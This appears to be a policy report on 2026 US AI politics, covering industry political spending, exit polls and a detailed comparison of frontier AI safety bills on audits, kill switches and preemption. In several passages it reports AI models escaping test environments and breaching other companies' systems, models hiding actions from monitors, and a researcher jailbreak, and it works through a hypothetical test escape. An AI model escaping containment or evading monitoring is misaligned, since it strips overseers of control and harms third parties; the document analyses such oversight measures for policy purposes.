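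The table lists these networks alongside other AI money. The spending totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and Public First supplied its own total. The figures for individual donors come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and the company figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Some money may be counted in more than one row, because Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman also gave to Leading the Future.

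| Source of money | Amount in the 2026 cycle | Who it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million spent | Both parties |
| Public First | More than $63 million spent | Both parties |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million given | Mainly Republicans |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $50 million given | Mainly Republicans |
| Meta | $65 million planned | Candidates in state-level contests |
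| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft | Donations through company PACs | Both parties |

Each network therefore had reason to keep AI policy bipartisan. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state laws, which would take Democratic votes in the Senate, so its support for both parties makes sense. But the group's best-known funders gave most of their political money to Republicans, which made it easier for Democrats to campaign against the AI industry as an ally of Trump.

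Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. Jacobson and colleagues argue that an issue can become partisan when its main advocates, including technology executives, seem to belong to one side. If Democrats come to see preemption as a project of Republican donors, Leading the Future will struggle to win the Democratic votes it needs.

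### What did the money buy?

The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic House primary in upper Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was the first major target of the industry network Leading the Future. The network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First, which favored regulation, spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future called this a success, but money alone does not explain the result because his side spent more.

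Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reported.

Public First did better in North Carolina. One of its PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she beat a progressive challenger in the March primary.

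In South Carolina's Senate race, two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million in total on the Republican Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham won only 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Miller and colleagues reported that one of the committees started spending in the final weeks, when her seat already looked at risk, and Republicans were losing across the country, so the result doesn't show that AI money caused her defeat.

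The groups' overall win records are also a poor guide to their influence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, while 10 of Public First's 17 did. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that most of those in competitive races lost. HR NEWS reported that the news site The Intercept analyzed FEC records in late October and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

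A winning candidate may not vote the way a donor hopes, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. In May it supported Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)). His bill would override state laws, as the network wants, but would also impose safety duties on developers.

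Voters could easily have missed that AI was the reason for the spending. The Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, some of which would not mention AI. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024. A candidate who wins this way knows who paid for the advertisements but has no public mandate on AI.

The money may have more influence on members who never become targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from AI safety. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thought members would now fear voters more. Election results can't show who is right, because they don't reflect a member's decision not to sponsor a bill. The industry also needs less from Congress than its opponents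 do, since stopping a bill in the Senate takes only 41 votes.

### Why the exit polls are not a vote for frontier safety

In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice for Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That may be true of AI policy in general, but the poll result does not show that these voters want Congress to test frontier models.

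The question combined AI and data centers, so the 56 percent would include both voters angry about a nearby data center and voters afraid of superintelligence. Journalists described the question differently. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gave the subject as AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentioned only data centers when it split the total into 23 percent who said "crucial" and 33 percent who said "major."

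Data centers are large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Most objections to them have little to do with what the models can do. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centers in their own words, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Respondents mentioned environmental damage in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and that category would include people worried about jobs or rich executives.

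Fifty-six percent of voters called AI and data centers a major factor, but other issues drew larger shares. Roughly nine in ten voters told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Voters can also call an issue a major factor without ranking it first. When they had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

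Opposition to data centers did not outweigh party loyalty either. In the August survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology, so the issue may have helped Democrats slightly. But according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most of the Republicans who voted were against a local data center and still predominantly backed Republican candidates.

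In the same NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, a finding more relevant to frontier AI. AP-NORC's finding on human control is more relevant still. But a member of Congress can't learn from either one whether voters want outside audits, a kill switch or a licensing agency. A new member who won by opposing a data center has made a promise about electricity bills and construction, which a law on testing frontier models would not fulfill.

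## What would the main AI safety bills do?

By the November 2026 election, members of Congress had made six main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. The full text of three is public: the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. News coverage gave the main idea but few details of John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act and the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had not released the text of their draft by mid-September.

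The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that in July six House members proposed independent security audits, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, and a new Commerce official in charge of AI security. This is almost certainly the FRONTIER Act rather than a seventh bill, since the Act has six sponsors, dates from the same month and contains both provisions.

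| Proposal and sponsors | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Enforcement and penalties | Effect on state law | Last action before the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Join an Energy Department testing program; hand over code, data and model weights on request | At least $1 million a day; no release while out of compliance | No provision | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
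| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925: Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Publish a risk framework, report incidents, hire outside auditors | Commerce, with federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bars new state duties on developers in three areas | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and to House Science, July 23, 2026 |
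| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to restrict a system or shut it down; report incidents | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | No provision on state AI laws | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act: Kennedy (R) | AI developers; threshold not reported | Build in a shutdown switch that the company controls | Not reported | Not reported | Rand Paul (R) blocked passage by unanimous consent, September 16, 2026 |
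| Draft by Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) and Cruz (R) | No text | Guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight | No text | No text | Talks had stalled by September 29, 2026 |
| Ban on superintelligence: Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Superintelligence; under Sanders's pause, other advanced AI too | Do not build it | A new federal monitoring agency; penalty not reported | Not reported | No timetable for a vote in mid-September 2026 |

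### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the government itself test AI models. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). It sets no minimum company size, so it would apply to OpenAI and also to a small firm that substantially modified a model this large and offered it to the public.

A covered developer would have to join the testing program and, on request, give the Energy Department its code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or foreign agents. It would check for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its developers, help an adversary make weapons or endanger critical infrastructure. The bill's list of incidents also includes "significant erosion"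 of civil liberties and of healthy labor markets, which reflects Hawley's wider complaints about AI and would be much harder to test for.

The department would give each company a report on its model. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, it would also have to use the test results to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. It would have to prepare options in case superintelligence seemed likely, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

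Under the bill, a company could not release a covered model unless it took part in the program, but the model would not have to pass the tests. If the tests showed that a model could help someone build a bioweapon, the Energy Department could warn the company and Congress, but the bill would not give it the power to block the release. Steve Bannon and his allies wanted the government to have that power.

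Critics can still object that the bill is disguised regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a security blog, noted that the bill would not formally let the Energy Department regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure, backed by fines, made it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. Growth is not certain, since Congress would have to pass another law to create licensing and the program has an end date. But it is fair to call the bill de facto regulation, because a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, leaves a small company little choice but to comply.

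The same post pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, which seems the more serious problem. Testing the strongest models against skilled attackers takes expert staff and a lot of computing power. Without these resources, the department could hold several companies' most valuable secrets and learn little from them.

Hawley and Blumenthal answered the charge of overreach in their September letter to congressional leaders by writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," Solender reported. That is a reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests, but it leaves open how the Energy Department would pay for them.

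Marsha Blackburn adopted much of the same approach. In March 2026, she released a draft of almost 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act, which would also place a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Her office's contents list includes an advanced AI evaluation program and an "obligation to participate," the same headings that Hawley and Blumenthal used. But her draft also covers children's online safety, AI companions and platforms' liability for what users post, so a senator who liked the testing would have to accept many other provisions to support the bill.

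### Private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave most of the testing to developers and private auditors. It grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft they released in June. The frontier part of that draft included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them.

The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Hawley and Blumenthal but adds duties as a company grows. The size tests look at the company's previous 36 months:

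- **Every frontier developer** would have to publish a report on each new model when releasing it, and report serious incidents to Commerce.
- **A large developer**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also have to register with Commerce, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An outside auditor would check once a year whether it had done so.
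- **A very large developer**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization that holds a Commerce license.

The annual auditor and the licensed verifier have different jobs. If a company's framework required only one afternoon of bioweapons testing, the auditor would check whether the company did that testing, while the verifier would judge whether one afternoon was enough.

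A verifier would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it had fixed or planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days of receiving it.

The verifier would apply an unusual standard. Under the bill, a model's risks are acceptable if its benefits outweigh them, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would therefore need to estimate how much good a model might do as well as how much harm. A company could argue that it was worth risking disaster because its model might cure diseases, and a safety auditor has no special ability to judge such a claim.

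It is also unclear what happens if a company refuses to fix a problem. The bill would fine a company for denying a verifier access, missing a report or misrepresenting its response, but sets no specific fine for leaving a recommended fix undone. Commerce could write rules that make some fixes compulsory, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

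The main weakness of this design is that the company would choose and pay its own verifier. A verifier with a reputation for strictness might lose business to a lenient one. The sponsors try to address this through the licensing rules. Commerce would have to confirm that an applicant was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. Commerce could also order an extra assessment whenever it wanted to check a result.

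Those rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the bill weakens another check by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Supporters could say that few firms would otherwise accept the risk of being sued over a catastrophe. But a careless verifier's main risk would be losing its license, and that depends on how strict Commerce is.

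The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defended verifiers more generally, arguing that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Its author works at Fathom, which helped invent the verifier model and so has an interest in seeing Congress adopt it, but the argument supports almost any outside testing, including Hawley's. One practical advantage of private verifiers over the Energy Department is that AI companies would pay for the work.

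Obernolte argues that the bill focuses on the biggest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road," as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The size tiers limit the cost for smaller companies. However, the bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Commerce would need new legislation from Congress to extend the law to cover them.

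The fines would also matter less to larger companies. A company that barely qualified as very large would take in about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the same fine would be less than 1 percent. Repeated violations could raise the total, and courts could order a company to comply.

### How long would the limit on state laws last?

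Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the version dated July 22 that Trahan's office posted, sets no end date for its limit on new state duties, so the limit would last until Congress changed the law. Roll Call reported in September that the act would override state laws for three years, and other accounts have used the same figure. That figure comes from the June draft, which Kelley described.

This makes the bill harder to accept for anyone who already objected to three years of preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

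The bill would also leave California's position unclear. On September 9, the state enacted the first law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a court might have to decide whether the duties in California's law counted as "new," because the bill doesn't define the word.

In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers to enforce Congress's standards rather than their states' own.

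### Who controls the off switch?

Three of the proposals deal with shutting down a model, and they differ on who should decide. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company. Lieu and Moran would require companies to have a shutdown switch and let Homeland Security order them to use it. Obernolte and Trahan would give a similar power to the Commerce Secretary.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off particular users or shut the system down entirely. Homeland Security would also have to consider a graduated approach, where a company might first slow the system, disable one capability or return to an earlier version. Shutting down a faulty model entirely could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it.

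Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened, and it would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody gets hurt.

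In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on his website, Lieu justified this power by saying the government should have "clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model. Moran said in the same article that AI would keep advancing "and it should," so he did not present the bill as a way to slow the technology. By August, Lieu was calling for Congress to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

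The best argument against the bill is that its definition of an incident is broad enough to be abused. Chatbots often do things their developers did not intend. An administration that disliked a company could treat a minor failure as loss of control and order a shutdown, and the company's appeal would not suspend the order. Lieu and Moran can reply that the response must be proportionate, that Homeland Security must report the order to Congress, and that the company can go to a federal appeals court. Those limits would help a company eventually, but it could lose many customers in just a few days offline.

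Kennedy's design avoids that danger by giving officials no control over the shutdown. Its weakness is that a company that loses money whenever it turns off its best model has a reason to wait. Kennedy's answer is that a company must at least be able to turn its model off. That would help if a company wanted to stop its model but couldn't, but it would help much less if the company was reluctant to stop it.

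The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the Lieu-Moran bill in some ways and more limited in others. The Commerce Secretary could act before any harm occurred, and could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. But the Secretary would first have to determine that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to create a weapon or evading its developer's control.

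A first order under the FRONTIER Act would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. After that process, the Secretary could issue a renewable 90-day final order. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison. The obvious objection is that a company could challenge the first order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. In response, the sponsors point to the short time limit and a rule that the Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing.

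### Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security?

Trahan prefers Commerce because she wants oversight "out in the open where the public can see it" and not hidden in the national security agencies, Roll Call reported. Under her bill, companies would publish their frameworks and redacted audits. Commerce already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have licensed the verifiers under the June draft.

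Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is based on the assumption that some of the most important work has to be secret. Publishing a test that showed exactly how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would be dangerous, and the Energy Department already handles nuclear secrets. But secrecy would leave voters and outside researchers with much less information. The Commerce Department could handle some of the secret work too, because the FRONTIER Act allows companies to redact reports for national security.

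The Department of Homeland Security makes the most sense for handling emergencies. Lieu and Moran would put their rules into the part of federal law that governs the department's cybersecurity agency. That agency would be useful if a model were breaking into power grids, but it is less obviously the right one to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from its developer.

These choices also determine which committees get the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put the Energy Department in charge but went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was negotiating a competing bill with Thune and Klobuchar. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. It could therefore need the cooperation of both chairs.

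In theory, Congress could combine the bills, with Energy testing models, Commerce licensing verifiers and Homeland Security handling emergencies. But it could not simply pass all three as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it specifically referred to that section of the FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

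Homeland Security could try to get around this by saying it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. A company facing a shutdown would dispute that. The same clause would limit President Trump, who has claimed that he alone should regulate AI. His administration could still stop a dangerous model, but only through the Commerce Secretary and subject to the bill's hearings and time limits.

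### The missing draft and the ban

The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft may have had the best chance of a Senate vote, but it is the hardest to assess. The Straits Times reported that Klobuchar said companies should have to "work with government experts to verify and test models." That sounds closer to Hawley's bill than to testing by private verifiers, but she did not say which department would do the testing or what would happen to a model that failed.

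Thune calls the draft the "right approach," but without a published text, that does little to answer Maria Cantwell's objections to a light-touch law. Whether she is right depends on the testing requirement and the preemption clause, which the sponsors had the most reason to keep negotiating in private.

Sanders and Casar reject the other proposals' assumption that a company may build a more powerful model if it takes enough care. Their ban would be hard to apply in advance, and Casar relies on the proposed monitoring agency to solve this problem. The agency could work if dangerous abilities appear gradually and inspectors recognize them in time, but if they appear suddenly, it might discover a violation only after the system was running. Sanders's broader pause therefore fits their argument better than the ban alone.

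Hawley and Blumenthal's bill shows how hard it is to define superintelligence. The bill describes it as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. This vague definition does little harm in a bill that only asks the Energy Department to study such systems, but under a ban, whether a company had broken the law would depend on it.

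### If a model escapes during a test

Suppose each proposal is law and in full effect, and a very large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. At 9 a.m. on Monday, its staff discover that the model has left the test environment and entered another company's server. They stop the model within an hour. Nobody has been hurt and the damage is small.

**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the developer would probably have to tell Commerce by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The bill gives it 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one occurred, and "loss of control" of a model counts as one. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer's lawyers might argue that staff who stopped the model within an hour had never lost control of it. That argument would be weak because the model had already broken into another company, and being wrong could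 cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The developer would also have to follow the incident plan in its own published framework. If its verifier decided that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell Commerce and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to explain its response to the verifier, and 21 days to send Commerce a plan with the verifier's opinion. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on the model only with evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk.

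The public might hear nothing about an incident for a long time. The incident report would go to Commerce confidentially, although state attorneys general who had opted in could see it. Commerce would publish only anonymous totals in its yearly report to Congress.

**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, the developer might not have to do anything new. The bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident, but it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The developer was running a structured test, so the exclusion might apply. If it does, Homeland Security could not order a shutdown either.

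Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the model escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment," which someone else's server is not. But it has no such definition for "other structured testing," so the developer would have a reasonable case. The bill also covers only companies that make a system available to customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so it could fall outside the law altogether unless Homeland Security counted the company's other products.

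This gap is awkward because Lieu cited the Hugging Face breach when he introduced the bill, according to Quartz, and the OpenAI models in that breach had escaped from a test. The posted text is dated July 13, ten days before he introduced it, so the drafters may not have had the breach in mind. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a model reaches an outside system.

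**The Hawley-Blumenthal bill** has no incident-reporting requirement, so the developer would not have to report the escape. Once the Energy Department learned of it, the department could ask for the model and information about it. Refusing would cost the developer at least $1 million a day and bar it from releasing the model. If the developer cooperated, it could still release the model later, whatever the tests showed.

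As Kennedy and news coverage described it, his bill would have required a working switch before the test began and let the developer decide whether to use it. Neither mentioned a duty to report. The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft might require government experts to examine the model, but nobody could identify a specific obligation without a text.

**The Sanders-Casar ban** would apply only if the model counted as superintelligence. Staff turned the model off within an hour, so it would not meet Casar's description of AI that humans can no longer control or turn off. Casar's proposed agency would be monitoring the developer and might learn about the escape that way. Under Sanders's pause, the developer might have had to stop work on the model before the test.

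None of the three published bills specifically requires the developer to tell the company whose server the model entered, so that company might still have to find out for itself.

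## How do incidents and hearings move AI legislation?

Most of the AI bills that drew attention in September 2026 predated the resignation that set off alarm about AI that month. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill a year earlier, and John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reviving one from the previous Congress. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before the resignation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The sponsors still needed a reason for their colleagues to take up these proposals. Political scientists call an event that supplies such a reason a focusing event.

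### What makes an event move Congress

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy to argue that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Occasionally a crisis draws attention to a problem when the politics are favorable, and somebody with a proposal presents it as the answer. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. He warned that windows close quickly, and that a crisis rarely puts an issue on the agenda unless it confirms something people already suspected or follows similar events.

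Thomas Birkland defined the idea more precisely in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event, as he defines it, is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn about it at about the same time, so nobody can prepare a reassuring account first. He found that these events have more effect when an organized group is ready to press for change.

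For a bill in Congress, the usual route has four steps:

1. Lawmakers and the public learn of a harm or danger.
2. Someone with a proposal presents it as the remedy.
3. A committee chair takes up the proposal.
4. Party leaders give it floor time before attention moves elsewhere.

Any member of Congress can take the second step alone. The last two steps usually need the majority party's support. None of the main frontier AI bills had cleared a committee by the November election.

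The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example of a focusing event that led to legislation. Congress had already been arguing over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, yet the Oil Pollution Act still took 17 months to become law, in August 1990. Congress's failure to pass an AI law between July and December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the year's incidents had no effect.

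The debate over the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island resembles the AI debate more closely. Supporters and opponents were both well organized, and they fought over whether the accident had exposed the dangers of nuclear power or shown that the safety systems worked. People who already disagree about a technology can draw opposite lessons from the same event.

### From Mythos to the Hugging Face breach

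In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, and limited it to selected customers. The company said the model could get past the cybersecurity of banks and government agencies. This was a warning about what a model could do, and Congress had no victim to hear from.

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI soon afterwards. Many members brought up Mythos, and Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might end in destruction, but others asked about federal workers' use of chatbots, sexual deepfakes, energy use and the war with Iran, AP reported. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told them he did not think AI would kill people, though he wanted the government to fund more safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would set safeguards in time, and the members left without a shared bill.

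In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on another Anthropic model, and the Commerce Department responded by putting export controls on that model and a version of Mythos. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month, but it had taken two frontier models off the market without a new law, so members of Congress who trusted the administration had less reason to think one was urgent.

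The July breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

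The bill's text was dated July 13, so the sponsors did not have to write it in two days. Quartz reported that Lieu presented the breach as an example of the shift "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." Two AI-safety groups praised the bill when it came out. This closely matches Kingdon's account, in which supporters of a finished proposal wait for a problem and act as soon as one appears.

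The bill might not have covered the breach, because it had an exclusion for structured testing. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, also used the breach to promote a bill. On September 9, they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for detecting and controlling AI agents, WLRN reported. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.

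The breach only partly meets Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But OpenAI had much of the evidence and could decide what to release. Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details," according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The attack was also much less visible to the public than an oil spill, and most participants in focus groups that August had not heard of it.

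### Why the September warnings spread further

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity in the company. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his essay asking AI companies to improve model capabilities more slowly.

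Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, found that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier safety warnings from staff at the two companies, mainly because lawmakers who rarely push hard in debates about AI spoke up. They included Patty Murray of Washington, the top Democrat on the committee that funds federal agencies, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona. Republicans Ted Cruz, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna also spoke up, but most of the lawmakers who did were Democrats.

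One plausible reason is that most politicians were hearing from an actual researcher for the first time, according to the communications adviser Sam Silverman in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. This can't be true of every senator, since the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, but it could be true of many members who don't sit on the relevant committees. Another plausible reason is that Coxon had given up money to speak, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

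The earlier incidents probably mattered more. By August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had escaped tests and hacked other organizations, so Coxon was describing a loss of control that companies had already started to report. This fits Kingdon's view that one event needs others around it to have an effect. The election was also only eight weeks away, which gave members a reason to respond publicly even if they had no plan to legislate.

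A warning is easier to dispute than a breach because it depends on the credibility of the person giving it. Cruz called the risks scary on television, but he and the White House adviser David Sacks also shared posts with questions about whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to dispute because OpenAI had admitted it.

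The September alarm also produced too many remedies. Within days, Ro Khanna of California called for a new regulatory agency, Ruben Gallego of Arizona for a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for urgent talks with China. Lieu promoted his kill switch, while Moran, his Republican partner, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking." In Kingdon's theory, someone must attach a proposal to a problem, but a majority is harder to build when a dozen people attach different ones.

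On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now." A week later, Everett and Gold judged that the window before the midterm elections was essentially shut. Johnson gave some of the little remaining floor time to the bill on data centers' electricity costs, which WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) described as a nod to voters' worries about AI. Leaders can therefore respond to public alarm about AI by taking up an easier bill on a related subject.

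Warnings continued after the election. Top Democrats demanded restrictions in late November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, this time with requests for Congress. He wanted the government to have the power to halt a model too powerful to contain. He also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. In Kingdon's terms, Amodei was now offering proposals as well as raising the alarm.

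### The scandal that came with a vehicle

An unrelated scandal in the fall moved bills on AI chip exports closer to passage. On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a former executive at Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her. Within weeks, members of both parties were trying to put stricter chip export controls into the NDAA, and Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions, Lau and colleagues reported.

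As before, the bills were ready, but this time sponsors could attach them to a must-pass bill and had support from the leaders of both parties. Republicans already agreed that China was a threat, so sponsors did not have to persuade them that the problem existed. The table compares this case with the earlier triggers.

| Trigger in 2026 | What had gone wrong | Proposals that sponsors promoted | Progress by early December |
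|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement, April | No known harm; a model had strong hacking skills | No single bill | Discussion at a House roundtable |
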